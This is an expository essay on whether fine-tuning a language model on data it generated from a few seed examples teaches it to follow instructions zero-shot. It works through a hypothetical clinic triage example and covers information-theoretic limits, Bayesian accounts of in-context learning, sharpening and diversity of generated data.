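# Whether training on few-shot self-generated data teaches a language model to follow instructions in a target domain without examples

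## The procedure, the question and the terms

Fine-tuning on self-generated data adapts a large language model, a program trained on a very large body of writing to predict text, to a particular kind of work. A developer puts a few worked examples into a prompt, the text the model reads before it answers. The model writes many more examples like them, and the developer trains the same model on what it wrote. The developer then tests the trained model by giving it only an instruction, without the examples. Models often do better on this test than they did before the training. This is surprising at first, because the few worked examples were almost the only information added from outside, and it is not obvious what a model could learn from its own writing.

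Training on model-generated data is attractive mostly for practical reasons. *Synthetic Data Generation Using Large Language Models* (Nadăs, Diosan and Tomescu, 2025) cites a comparison on film reviews in which 3,000 human labels cost between $221 and $300, while OpenAI's GPT-3 produced 3,000 examples for $14.37. However, a classifier trained on 6,000 GPT-3 examples reached only 76% accuracy, compared with 88% for one trained on the 3,000 human-labelled reviews. *SELF-GUIDE* (Zhao, Jia and colleagues, 2024) adds that having a model write its own data spares the developer the costs and legal hurdles of using a stronger model.

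### From three examples to 5,000

A hypothetical clinic wants to sort messages from patients under three labels: urgent, appointment and prescription. This sorting is the task. The target domain is the field or family of tasks in which the developer wants the trained model to work, which here is all of the clinic's correspondence.

The procedure starts with seed examples, which people write and which go into a prompt to start the generation of data. For instance, a receptionist labels three messages by hand: "My chest has felt tight since this morning" (urgent), "Can I move Tuesday's check-up?" (appointment) and "I have two days of blood pressure tablets left" (prescription). The developer puts them under an instruction: "Label the patient's message as urgent, appointment or prescription." A prompt that includes worked examples of the task is called few-shot, while a zero-shot prompt has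 only the instruction and the new message. Processing a prompt doesn't change the model's weights, the numbers that fix its behaviour. Any adapting the model does from the prompt alone is called in-context learning.

The developer then runs the few-shot prompt repeatedly until the model has written 5,000 new labeled messages. These are self-generated data, training examples written by the same model that will later train on them. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) gives one such prompt, in which the model is to infer "the task style, answer format, and expected level of reasoning" from the examples and write new instructions that resemble them without duplicating them. Zhao and colleagues split the work into two passes. The model first writes inputs. For a sorting task, it writes each input to fit a randomly chosen label in the prompt,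 so that one label doesn't crowd out the rest. The model then labels each input with the seeds in view. Simple rules remove bad examples, including any whose length is more than two standard deviations from the average length of the seeds. This rule deliberately carries at least one surface feature of the seeds, their length, into the data, using an average taken from at most three examples.

Fine-tuning follows, that is, further training that changes the model's weights on a chosen dataset. Write $I$ for the instruction, $x_i$ for a generated message and $y_i$ for its label. Training adjusts the weights $\theta$ to make this sum small:

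$$-\sum_{i=1}^{5000} \log p_\theta(y_i \mid I, x_i)$$

Each term is small when the model gives the label a high probability. The formula does not include the seeds, which were in the model's prompt when it wrote the labels, so the model is trained to produce the same labels without them. The copy that wrote the training outputs is the teacher, and the copy in training is the student. Both start with the same weights. Training a student to answer without a prompt as the teacher did with it is called context distillation. The clinic's procedure is closely similar, except that the teacher also makes up the messages.

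In the last step, the zero-shot test, the student labels real messages it has never seen, given only the instruction, and the clinic counts the correct labels. Where the answer is free text, researchers often report ROUGE-L, a 0 to 100 score for word overlap between the model's answer and a reference answer. The obvious comparison is with the original model under the same zero-shot prompt. A harder comparison is with the original model when its prompt also includes the three seeds. A student that only matches that result has moved the effect of the prompt into its weights and gained nothing else. Not every similar study includes a zero-shot test. Zhao and colleagues keep the three examples in the prompt during both training and testing, so their student never has to work from the instruction alone.

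The clinic's choice of starting model also matters. A base model is trained only to predict text, and may well answer a patient's message by writing another patient's message. An instruction-tuned model is also trained to answer requests. If a base model scores higher on the zero-shot test after training, it may have learned only that a label should come next.

### Where the method came from

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced GPT-3 and showed that examples in a prompt could improve its performance without any change to its weights. On a set of trivia questions, the model scored 64.3% with only an instruction, 68.0% with one example and 71.2% with several. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) rewrote more than 60 existing datasets as instructions and fine-tuned a model of 137 billion parameters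 (weights) on them. The resulting model, FLAN, outperformed the larger GPT-3 in zero-shot use (without examples in the prompt) on 20 of 25 datasets, all from types of task that FLAN had not trained on. In February 2022, *Generating Training Data with Language Models* used one pretrained model to generate training data for another. In December, *Self-Instruct* (Wang, Kordi and colleagues, 2022) fine-tuned GPT-3 on instructions that GPT-3 itself had generated.

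### Three accounts of what the student learns

In their work on in-context learning, Brown and colleagues could not tell whether examples in a prompt teach a model a task from scratch or only help it recognise a task from pretraining, its original training on general text. They thought the answer lay somewhere between the two and varied by task. The same question applies to the whole procedure of training a model on its own examples. There are roughly three accounts of what this training does, and all three can be true at once, to varying degrees.

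The surface-copying account is the most deflationary. It holds that the clinic's student has learned only that messages are short and that the answer is one of three lower-case words. Learning this can raise the score a lot if the original model tended to give rambling answers. The account predicts that the gain will survive shuffling the labels in the training data, since shuffled labels look the same, and that it will shrink as real messages look less like the seeds. Shuffling labels is an ablation, an experiment that removes or scrambles one ingredient to see how much it contributed.

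On the task-learning account, the student has learned the rule for sorting or, in a stronger version, something about the domain, such as which complaints are urgent. Correct labels should then matter a great deal, and so should coverage, the share of the real variety of a task or domain that appears in the generated data. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) gives the arithmetic for a model's prediction error, which also applies to accuracy. If the data cover only 40% of what patients write about, and training adds 20 points of accuracy there and none elsewhere, overall accuracy rises by 8 points. Few-shot prompts could limit coverage because, as Nadăs and colleagues note, the model may keep repeating the patterns of its few examples.

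Elicitation means bringing out an ability that the model already had from pretraining, rather than teaching a new one. On this account, the original model could already sort the messages but didn't when asked. *LIMA* (2023) introduced the best-known version, the superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that knowledge and capabilities come almost entirely from pretraining, and that later tuning teaches the model which format to use with its users. If so, a small dataset should be enough, and LIMA used 1,000 examples. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) objected that the supporting experiments mostly measured chat style, where cosmetic changes can improve results a lot, and provided little evidence about skills such as reasoning. The objection is fair, because an account that holds for tone of voice may not hold for triage.

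Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, tried to make the hypothesis precise by restating it as a claim about program length. For a task $T$ and a target score $\delta$, let $C(T_\delta)$ be the length of the shortest program that reaches the score, and $C(T_\delta \mid \theta)$ the length of the shortest one that does so with access to a model's weights $\theta$. Under the hypothesis, $C(T_\delta)$ is large and $C(T_\delta \mid \theta)$ is small for many useful tasks. They found programs as short as 151 kilobytes that achieved strong performance on some tasks. With models fresh from pretraining, however, reaching the best performance typically took programs of megabytes to gigabytes, so a base model can have an ability that takes a long program to bring out. Further training reduced the required length by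 several orders of magnitude.

Under this definition, any success of the procedure in the clinic example would almost automatically count as elicitation. A program containing three messages, an instruction and a short training script can make the model write its 5,000 examples again, so the examples add nothing to the program's length. This seems too easy a test for elicitation, because it leaves open whether the student can now do something that no reasonable prompt would have got out of the original model, which is closer to what "teaching" ordinarily means.

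The score before training also cannot establish whether training elicited an ability or taught it, because a latent ability and a missing one can look identical in a zero-shot test, as Donoway and colleagues point out. The two cases should differ in how performance improves with more examples. They offer toy models meant only as illustrations. Suppose a model assigns equal probability to $m$ readings of a task. "What is 2 + 2?", for instance, could call for "4" or for "a simple addition problem". One example that fits only a single reading removes all $\log_2 m$ bits of uncertainty, or four bits if there are 16 readings. Elicitation should therefore produce a large gain from very few examples and little after that, while teaching a task with many separate parts should produce slower progress until the data have covered the parts. But answer format also comes early in their toy models, well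 before capability. Elicitation and surface copying would therefore both produce a steep early gain, and a learning curve alone cannot distinguish them.

### Four levels of transfer

The table sorts the possible tests by what has changed since training, which helps in asking how far from the training data the student still does better. Its entries are rough, and a defender of any of the accounts could dispute some of them.

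| What changes at the test | In the clinic | Surface copying predicts | Task learning predicts | Elicitation predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New inputs for the same task | Next month's messages | A gain on messages that look like the seeds | A gain, within the coverage of the data | A gain, if the ability was there |
| New wording of the instruction | "Which desk should deal with this?" | Most of the gain goes | The gain stays | Unclear: the old wording may have become the cue |
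| New tasks in the same domain | Drafting a reply to the patient | No gain, perhaps harm (the student replies "urgent") | A gain if the student learned about the domain, none if it learned only to sort | A gain where the model already had the ability |
| Other domains | Sorting complaints to a bank | A little at most, from the one-word format | Little or none | A gain if what came out was a general readiness to follow instructions |

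Testing on new inputs for the same task is the least informative of the four tests, because nearly every hypothesis predicts some gain there, and success on it does not establish success on tasks further from the training data. In *OPT-IML*, Iyer, Lin and colleagues (2022) give direct evidence that performance can improve at one level and not at another. They tested an instruction-tuned model on fresh examples of tasks it had trained on, on new tasks from familiar categories, and on tasks from categories it had never met. (Their categories are kinds of task, such as question answering, and only approximate a domain such as medicine.) When they raised the number of training tasks in stages from 16 to 1,024, scores on new tasks rose in both familiar and unfamiliar categories, while scores on the trained tasks stayed the same. Wei and colleagues found that instruction tuning lowered performance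 on held-out types of task in models with 8 billion parameters or fewer.

Rewording the instruction can lower accuracy substantially, even though it seems the mildest of these changes. In *Evaluating the Zero-shot Robustness of Instruction-tuned Language Models*, Sun, Shaib and Wallace (2023) had 36 graduate students write new instructions for standard test tasks. Across five models, average accuracy was 2.2 to 5.6 points lower with these instructions than with wordings from the training data. One model, examined more closely, did better with an instruction for the wrong task that it had seen in training than with a correct instruction it had not seen. That result is hard to explain if the model was relying on the instruction's meaning. These models are old and had at most 13 billion parameters, but the weakness has persisted. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*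 (2025) found that changing a limit from "at most 600" to "at most 610" could make many test cases fail.

Researchers also define "unseen" differently. Some call a task unseen if its dataset was absent from training, even when the model trained on a dozen similar tasks. Wei and colleagues use a stricter definition and leave out the whole cluster of related tasks, so a model tested on logical entailment has trained on no entailment data. A clinic student that correctly sorts messages from a second clinic has succeeded at an unseen task under the looser definition, but has only handled new inputs under the stricter one.

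## What theory allows a model to learn from its own examples

A student that sorts the clinic's messages well may have learned the clinic's rule, or only the original model's best guess at it. The guess can differ from the rule whenever the three seed examples fit more than one rule, which they nearly always do. The main theoretical result about self-generated data is that training on it can't give the student any information about the rule beyond what the seeds and the starting weights already held, though the student's zero-shot score can still rise a lot.

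### The prompt as evidence about a task

The argument starts from *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie et al., 2021), which proposes that models learn from examples in a prompt through Bayesian inference, weighing hypotheses by how well they predict the evidence. In the paper's idealised pretraining text, each document comes from a hidden concept, such as "short biography", which determines what tends to follow what. Biographies usually go from a name to a nationality to an occupation. To predict such text well, a model has to infer the concept from the earlier sentences. If a prompt pairs Einstein with "German" and Gandhi with "Indian", and then gives Marie Curie's name, the same inference leads to "Polish", although ordinary documents rarely look like that prompt.

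Let $D$ be the seeds, $x$ a new message, $y$ its label and $\theta$ the unknown task (not the weights, as in the earlier formula). The prompted model's prediction is then

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, \theta)\, p(\theta \mid D)\, d\theta$$

The first factor is the probability of the label if $\theta$ were the task, and the second is the probability of $\theta$ given the seeds. The prediction is therefore an average over all the tasks that the seeds leave open. (Strictly, the new message is also slight evidence about the task. The formula ignores this.)

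More examples concentrate the average on fewer tasks. Xie and colleagues show that $n$ examples change a rival task's weight, relative to the true task's, by a factor of $\exp(n \cdot r_n)$, where $r_n$ is the average log ratio of the probability the rival gives each example to the probability the true task gives it. If the rival gives each example half the probability that the true task does, its relative weight falls to an eighth after three examples and to about a millionth after twenty. But a rival keeps its relative weight if it predicts all three seed examples as well as the true task does.

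Xie and colleagues' proof needs strong assumptions. The model must reproduce the distribution of its pretraining text exactly, the task must be among the concepts behind that text, and the task must differ enough from every other concept to outweigh the unusual format of the prompt. Even then, the model's best guess is optimal only in the limit of infinitely many examples, whereas the clinic has three. The researchers also trained small networks on artificial text and found that accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples, as the theory predicts. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) extends the Bayesian account from toy settings to large models.

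### Two rules that fit the same seeds

Suppose two rules fit all three of the clinic's seeds. Under the danger rule, a message is urgent if the patient may need care today. Under the symptom rule, it is urgent if the patient describes any symptom. Under both rules, the tight chest is urgent and the check-up and the tablets are not. They differ on "My knee still aches a bit after long walks", which is a request for an appointment under the danger rule but urgent under the symptom rule. If the model, given the seeds, puts a weight of 0.7 on the danger rule and 0.3 on the symptom rule, it will label the knee message "appointment" 70% of the time and "urgent" 30% of the time.

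The student trains on these labels. Write $p$ for the teacher's distribution over labels and $q$ for the student's. The average training loss per example, known as cross-entropy, splits into two parts:

$$-\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\,\log q(y \mid x) = H(p) + \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)$$

The first part, $H(p)$, is the randomness of the teacher's labels, which the student can't change. The second part measures the distance between the two distributions and is zero only when they are the same. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) states the standard result that no model can reach a higher expected likelihood than the process that generated the data. With unlimited samples and enough flexibility, the student therefore converges to the teacher's mixture, including its 70/30 split.

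Suppose the model writes 10,000 labelled messages and the rules disagree on 1,000 of them. About 700 of those labels will follow the danger rule and 300 the symptom rule. These labels are no evidence for either rule, because the model would have written the same mixture whichever rule the receptionist had in mind. The weights on the two rules therefore stay at 0.7 and 0.3. A statistician who mistook the labels for observations of real patients might draw confident but unfounded conclusions about the clinic.

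The effect on accuracy depends on how the student picks its answers. Suppose the rules also disagree on a tenth of the real messages. A student that samples its labels from the 70/30 split is right 97% of the time if the danger rule is correct and 93% of the time if the symptom rule is. Under greedy decoding, where the student always gives its most likely answer, the split becomes 100/0, and accuracy is 100% if the danger rule is correct and 90% if the symptom rule is. Weighted by the model's own 70/30 odds, average accuracy is 97.0% with greedy decoding and 95.8% with sampling. This gain doesn't come from training, since the original model would get it too by using greedy decoding with the seeds in its prompt.

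A single real example does far more. Suppose the receptionist labels the knee message "appointment", and there is a 5% chance that a label is a slip. The label then has probability 0.95 under the danger rule and 0.05 under the symptom rule, and the weight on the danger rule becomes

$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.95}{0.7 \times 0.95 + 0.3 \times 0.05} \approx 0.98$$

Had the receptionist written "urgent", the weight would have fallen to about 0.11.

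The general form of this result is the data processing inequality. Li, Sun and Deng (2026) give a short proof in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, and it carries over to the clinic as follows. Write $\mathrm{MI}(A;B)$ for the mutual information between $A$ and $B$, the amount that knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other, and let $S$ be the generated dataset. The chain rule for information allows two ways of splitting what the seeds and the generated data together reveal about the task:

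$$\mathrm{MI}(\theta; D, S) = \mathrm{MI}(\theta; D) + \mathrm{MI}(\theta; S \mid D) = \mathrm{MI}(\theta; S) + \mathrm{MI}(\theta; D \mid S)$$

Given the seeds and the starting weights, $S$ depends only on random numbers, so $\mathrm{MI}(\theta; S \mid D) = 0$. Therefore $\mathrm{MI}(\theta; S) = \mathrm{MI}(\theta; D) - \mathrm{MI}(\theta; D \mid S)$, which is at most $\mathrm{MI}(\theta; D)$. The same reasoning applies to the step from the generated data to the student's final weights. Li and colleagues also predict that a model trained repeatedly on its own output will get worse, a decline known as model collapse. That prediction relies on errors from finite samples and imperfect training as well as on the inequality, which only rules out a gain in information.

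### How far real models fit the argument

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) tested the Bayesian account in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* and rejected it. Their test applies where the order of the examples carries no meaning. A Bayesian forecaster's prediction for the next item, $Z_{n+1}$, must then match its prediction for a later item, $Z_{n+k}$, once it has filled the gap with its own guesses and averaged over them:

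$$p(Z_{n+1} = z \mid Z_{1:n}) = p(Z_{n+k} = z \mid Z_{1:n})$$

This is the martingale property. A model without it can change its predictions just by generating data, an effect Falck and colleagues call "introspective hallucinations".

They showed several models 50 flips of a biased coin, had the models continue the sequence, and compared the results with those of a Bayesian reference. Over 25 further flips, most models stayed within the reference's range, with GPT-4 the main exception. Over 100 flips, models left the range more often. With numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed a small text task about symptoms and disease.

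In the clinic, such a failure would mean that the teacher's labels follow some other split, perhaps 85/15. The limit on information would still hold, because the proof requires only that the seeds, the weights and chance determine the generated data, not that the model is Bayesian. A teacher that drifts while writing can move away from 70/30, but nothing makes it more likely to move towards the receptionist's actual rule than away from it.

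Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) defended a weaker version of the Bayesian account in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*. They accept that a model whose predictions change with the order of the examples can't be exactly Bayesian, and measure how much worse its predictions are as a result. After 256 observed symbols, two models from the Qwen2.5 family came within 0.011 to 0.039 bits per symbol of the Bayesian reference on simple sequences. This is close, but the task was very easy and the models had seen a great many examples. When the smaller model had to continue pairs of numbers, the gap was 0.131 bits after 100 examples and 0.388 bits after 25, so the match may be worse still for a prompt with three.

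Later results are also mixed. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly with its earlier answers in view. Its probabilities drifted for about the first five answers and then settled, though the researchers note that a stable average does not prove that the martingale property holds. *BayesBench* (2026) found that, on coin flips, small models often stayed too close to 50%, while larger ones were frequently overconfident. A larger model might therefore write a more lopsided mixture than the seeds justify.

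Even if the model is a perfect Bayesian, it matters whether it writes its examples separately or in one long list. Falck and colleagues explain that such a model's predictions settle on a single $\theta$ as it keeps conditioning on its own output. If the clinic's teacher wrote all 10,000 messages in one list, each early label would influence the later ones. About 70% of such lists would settle on the danger rule and 30% on the symptom rule. A student trained on one list could then apply a single rule, selected by chance, with great confidence. The clinic avoids this by starting each example from a fresh prompt.

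### What the original weights contribute

Gan and Liu seem at first to contradict the inequality. In *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of Synthetic Data in LLM Post-Training*, Gan and Liu (2024) argue that generated data contain more than the prompt does, because the generating model adds knowledge from its own training. They call this a reverse bottleneck and measure it with $\Delta I$, the content of the output that did not come from the prompt. Their main bound has roughly this form:

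$$\text{error} \le C\,(d_1 + d_2) + k\sqrt{\frac{R - \Delta I}{n}}$$

The error is the gap between the trained model's loss on the real task and its loss on the generated data. The distance $d_1$ separates the real task from the generating model's usual output, and $d_2$ separates that output from the final dataset. $R$ collects the remaining terms, such as noise from curating the data. $n$ is the number of generated examples, and $C$ and $k$ are constants here. More information from the generator lowers the bound. But if the other quantities stay fixed, generating more examples shrinks only the second part of the bound and does not reduce $d_1$ or $d_2$.

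Gan and Liu tested the idea only on Gaussian mixtures, because they lacked the computing power for real language models. Synthetic data helped more when the generator covered more parts of the target that the seeds had missed. However, the learner in this simulation started from scratch, whereas the clinic's student starts as a copy of its teacher and already has whatever the teacher knows about sick notes or children's fevers. The synthetic data therefore adds information beyond the prompt, but none beyond what the student's weights already contain. Random gibberish would also score high on $\Delta I$, because much of its content did not come from the prompt, so other terms in the bound have to penalise it.

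The most obvious source of the student's gain is the seed examples in the teacher's prompt. Given only the instruction, the original model may spread probability over many interpretations of the task. The seeds narrow these for the teacher, and training on the teacher's outputs puts that effect into the student's weights.

A short calculation shows why this works only if something differs between the two prompts. If a model with weights $w$ trains on exact samples of its own answers to the same prompt, the expected update is zero:

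$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_w}\big[\nabla_w \log p_w(y)\big] = \nabla_w \sum_y p_w(y) = \nabla_w 1 = 0$$

*Temperature, Not Knowledge* (Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque, 2026) uses this identity to show that self-training doesn't have to change a model systematically. In the clinic, the samples come from the few-shot prompt, but the update uses the zero-shot prompt. The expected update is therefore not zero at the start, and it becomes zero only when the student's zero-shot answers match the teacher's few-shot answers.

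The gain from this source can't exceed the difference between the original model's few-shot and zero-shot scores, which a developer can measure in advance. That difference could be very large for a base model that doesn't recognise the instruction as a request. The argument also covers only the instruction in the training data and the kinds of message that the teacher writes. It doesn't predict how the student will respond to a reworded instruction or to the clinic's request for a draft reply, because the training loss doesn't measure those cases. The student's behaviour there depends on how fine-tuning generalises.

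### Filters that bring in outside information

The inequality assumes that nothing correlated with the true task enters after the seeds. A filter can break that assumption. Li and colleagues extend the bound by adding an outside signal $F$, such as a proof checker, a set of software tests or a fixed list of marking criteria. With $Z$ for the trained model, the bound becomes

$$\mathrm{MI}(\theta; Z) \le \mathrm{MI}(\theta; D) + \mathrm{MI}(\theta; F \mid D)$$

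The last term is the information about the task that the filter provides beyond what is in the seeds. Random sampling adds nothing to this term, but it supplies the filter with varied candidates.

A nurse who read the clinic's generated messages and deleted the wrong labels would be such a filter. If the danger rule is correct, the nurse removes the 300 labels that follow the symptom rule, and the student learns a 100/0 split. The length filter that Zhao and colleagues use takes its threshold from the seeds, so it adds almost no new information about the task, though it may still clean up the data. Having the same model check its own labels given the same seeds has a similar weakness, because the check carries the same 70/30 uncertainty.

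Fine-tuning doesn't necessarily make good use of the available information. Suppose the nurse has time to check only 100 of the 1,000 disputed messages and deletes 30. The data now contain 700 labels for the danger rule and 270 for the symptom rule, so the student's split moves from 70/30 to about 72/28. A Bayesian reasoner would have been almost certain of the rule after the first check or two. The nurse would do better to add one corrected message to the seeds and have the model regenerate the whole dataset.

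An outside signal also has to stay fixed. Li and colleagues describe a judge model that had to infer its own criteria for good answers and then trained repeatedly on its own verdicts. It rejected more answers each round until it rejected nearly all of them, although the answers it judged had not changed.

### Sharpening and the cost of computation

Mutual information does not measure how hard a fact is to extract, so Finzi and colleagues think the data processing inequality is a poor guide to synthetic data. Their example is AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at several games by learning from the rules, without studying human games. It gained almost no information in the strict sense, because the rules already determine the best moves, but for any real player there is an enormous difference between knowing the rules and knowing the best moves. *Large Language Models are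 Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) is far more sceptical about self-improvement. It still accepts that more computation can make more of the information usable, although the inequality limits the total.

The objection is a good one, but it doesn't apply to the clinic's two rules. Computation can find the best move in chess because the rules of the game determine it. It can't recover which rule the receptionist meant, since the three seeds don't contain that information. Computation could help with another part of the job, such as working out that a particular mix of symptoms is dangerous, if the model's weights already contain the necessary facts.

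*Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) turned this idea into a theory of self-training called sharpening. A model can easily compute the probability of a given answer, but finding its most probable answer can be intractable, because the number of possible answers grows exponentially with length. Training can do this search in advance. The developer samples many answers to each question, keeps the one to which the model assigns the highest probability, and fine-tunes the model on those answers. The trained model then produces such answers directly.

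Greedy decoding picks one word at a time, so it doesn't always find a model's most probable answer. Suppose 60% of the probability is spread evenly over ten answers that begin with "First", and the remaining 40% is on a single answer that begins with "Since". Greedy decoding starts with "First" and ends with an answer of probability 6%. Huang and colleagues prove that greedy decoding always finds the most probable answer if that answer has more than half of the total probability, so sharpening a model past that point is enough. The clinic's labels are one word long, so greedy decoding already finds the most probable label and sharpening can add little.

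Huang and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the number of samples needed for sharpening grows with the average of $1/\pi(y^*\mid x)$, where $\pi(y^*\mid x)$ is the probability the model initially gives its own best answer. If that probability is one in a thousand, a developer can expect to need on the order of a thousand samples per question. The result applies to methods that only sample from the model and read off probabilities. Methods that explore more actively can sometimes do better.

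Huang and colleagues sampled 50 answers per question and trained the model on the most likely one. Accuracy rose relative to greedy decoding by 19.2% for the small model Phi-3.5-Mini on the MATH set of competition problems, by 12.5% on a logic test, and by only 1.8% on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. These figures probably overstate the method's benefit, because the researchers chose pairs of model and task that looked promising and reported the best point during training. The questions came from existing datasets, whereas the clinic's model has to invent its own inputs. Choosing the most likely of several answers, without any training, sometimes lowered accuracy. One cause was a weak starting model. Another was that short answers tend to be more probable, so this method favoured answers that left out the reasoning.

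Whether sharpening helps depends on whether the model's confidence tracks the truth. A convenient way to describe different degrees of sharpening is the power distribution, in which each answer's probability is raised to a power $\alpha$ and the results are rescaled to sum to one. With $\alpha = 2$ the clinic's 70/30 split becomes about 84/16, and with $\alpha = 4$ about 97/3. *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning* (2026) analyses how the probability $P$ of a correct answer changes with $\alpha$. Differentiating gives

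$$\frac{dP}{d\alpha} = P(1-P)\,(\mu_C - \mu_I)$$

where $\mu_C$ and $\mu_I$ are the average log-probabilities that the original model gives to the correct and incorrect answers, weighted by the power distribution. Sharpening raises accuracy when the correct answers are the more probable ones and lowers it otherwise. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) cites work by Karan and Du in which sampling from the power distribution, without any further training, matched strong reinforcement learning in reasoning accuracy. That favours the elicitation account for these gains, since the untrained model could already produce the answers at a higher computing cost.

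Ordinary fine-tuning can also sharpen a model by accident. Sumit and colleagues ran five rounds in which a model with 1.7 billion parameters answered 3,000 trivia questions and trained on its own answers. By the fifth set of answers, the randomness of its output had fallen by 60%. Most of the fall came from training on each answer twice, and the rest from a common sampling setting that drops unlikely words. In a single run without either, the randomness stayed flat, as the zero-update calculation predicts. Accuracy on a separate multiple-choice test barely changed, from 57.3% to 56.7%, but it fell from 86.7% to 80.0% among the 20% of answers in which the model was most confident. They never removed a prompt, so the experiment isolates the effect of self-training when there is no prompt effect to absorb.

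In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) found a similar dependence on the starting model in reinforcement learning, where a model trains on rewards for its answers. They compared methods that reward a model for confidence or for agreement among its own answers. Accuracy rose and then fell under all of them, and when it fell depended mainly on how well the model's initial confidence matched correctness. With small datasets, accuracy did not fall. Early evidence also suggested steadier progress on tasks where checking an answer is easier than producing one. The clinic's sorting task has no such check, because nothing in a message about a sore knee can confirm which rule the receptionist meant.

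## What a few-shot prompt makes a model generate

The limit on information applies to what the generated labels can reveal about the clinic's rule, not to which messages the model writes. If the model writes 5,000 variations on a tight chest, a moved check-up and a supply of tablets, the student gets no practice with anything else, however good the labels are. Developers can check for this problem before training by measuring how varied the generated messages are.

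### Measuring a generated dataset

Most measures of variety start from an embedding model, which turns a text into a vector (a long list of numbers) so that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine similarity of two vectors $u$ and $v$ is

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

Cosine similarity equals 1 when two texts' vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. A high average over all pairs of texts means the dataset is repetitive. The Vendi score converts the same similarities into an effective number of different texts. Four messages score 2 if two are copies of one text and the other two are copies of an unrelated text.

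Counting different words is a poor way to measure the diversity of a model's outputs, because varied wording can hide repetitive content. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compared a base model with versions of it that had gone through further training. One trained version wrote stories with more varied wording than the base model's, but with more similar content. Its score for varied word use was 0.80, compared with 0.23 for the base model, while the average embedding distance between its stories (one minus the cosine similarity) was 0.20, compared with 0.54.

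Average similarity also doesn't show what the generated data is missing. To find out, a developer can list the topics in a sample of real data and count how many appear in the generated data. This measures coverage directly, though the result depends on how finely the developer divides the topics.

A dataset can cover every topic in the wrong proportions. Suppose 10% of the clinic's real messages are urgent, 60% are about appointments and 30% are about prescriptions. The clinic's model writes each message to fit a label chosen at random, so about a third of its messages fall under each label. A measure of distance from real data, such as the Wasserstein distance, can measure this mismatch. The Wasserstein distance is the least work needed to turn one distribution into another, where work is the amount moved times how far it moves. If any two labels are one unit apart, about 27% of the generated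 messages would have to change label, so the distance is about 0.27. For whole texts, researchers measure the distance between embeddings.

None of the diversity measures accounts for text quality. Random strings of words would score as very diverse, so a diversity score means little without a measure of quality.

### Base and instruction-tuned generators

*BARE* (Zhu, Asawa and colleagues, 2025) compared base and instruction-tuned models at writing a dataset from a few seed examples. The base models' data were generally more varied, although an instruction-tuned model seems the natural choice for writing data because it will do as the prompt asks. In one count, the base model covered 19 of 20 topics. For the instruction-tuned model, the figure is 14 of 20 in the paper's text but 60%, which would be 12, in a caption.

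The base model did less well on a programming task, predicting the correct output for a given input, where it repeated phrases from the prompt. This is a natural failure for a model that only continues text, because if three seeds share a phrase, a fourth example containing it is a likely continuation. If all three of the clinic's seeds had begun with "Can I", a base model might well have written thousands of messages beginning the same way. The surface-copying account would then already be true of the data before the student trained on it.

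In Zhu and colleagues' remedy, Base-Refine, a base model drafts the examples and an instruction-tuned model then corrects each one. Because the instruction-tuned model doesn't choose the subjects, its tendency to repeat the same few matters less. On GSM8K's arithmetic problems, a small student trained on the refined data scored about twice as high as one trained on data from an instruction-tuned model alone, although the exact accuracies differ between the paper's text and its tables. SIEVE, a method for specialising a model to one domain, also uses a base model to vary its data. Base-Refine's data are only partly self-generated, because the two models have different weights, even if they share their pretraining, and the student can start from only one of them.

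Karouzos and colleagues studied when in training a model's answers lose variety. They used Olmo 3, an open model with a copy released after every training stage, and sampled 16 answers to each prompt on 15 tasks, much as the clinic runs one prompt thousands of times. Two versions of the model went through supervised fine-tuning (imitating example answers), then training on pairs of better and worse answers, then reinforcement learning. The reasoning version, Think, kept 38% of the base model's semantic diversity, and the general-purpose version, Instruct, kept 34%. Versions that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning kept 93% on average.

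Think lost 62% of the base model's diversity in supervised fine-tuning alone, on about 2.3 million examples written by two other models. Instruct, whose examples came from a wider mix of sources, was 38% below the base model after that stage and lost another 23 points in the next. This suggests that imitating very few teachers greatly reduces a model's diversity, which is a concern for a clinic whose student has only one. But the comparison is imperfect because Instruct started from the already narrowed Think model and regained some diversity.

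Karouzos and colleagues found that most of the diversity lost on a set of short Python exercises was among incorrect answers, since only 38% of the fall remained when they counted correct answers alone. On a test of following precise instructions, 83% of the fall remained.

### Eliciting an ability and steering to a new distribution

The narrowness of instruction-tuned models is a little puzzling, since the seeds are in the prompt and these models are supposed to follow prompts well. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) explains it by separating two uses of examples. Examples can elicit an ability, as when a few translated sentences get a base model to translate. They can also steer a model towards a distribution it would not otherwise produce, such as one person's answers to a survey. Steering requires the examples to override the model's expectations. In the terms of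 the Bayesian argument, the model has to keep many hypotheses open and update on the prompt.

The clinic needs both elicitation and steering. Recognising that the job is to sort messages is mostly elicitation. Steering makes the model write messages the way this clinic's patients do, with half-sentences and misspelt drug names, and adopt the receptionist's idea of what counts as urgent.

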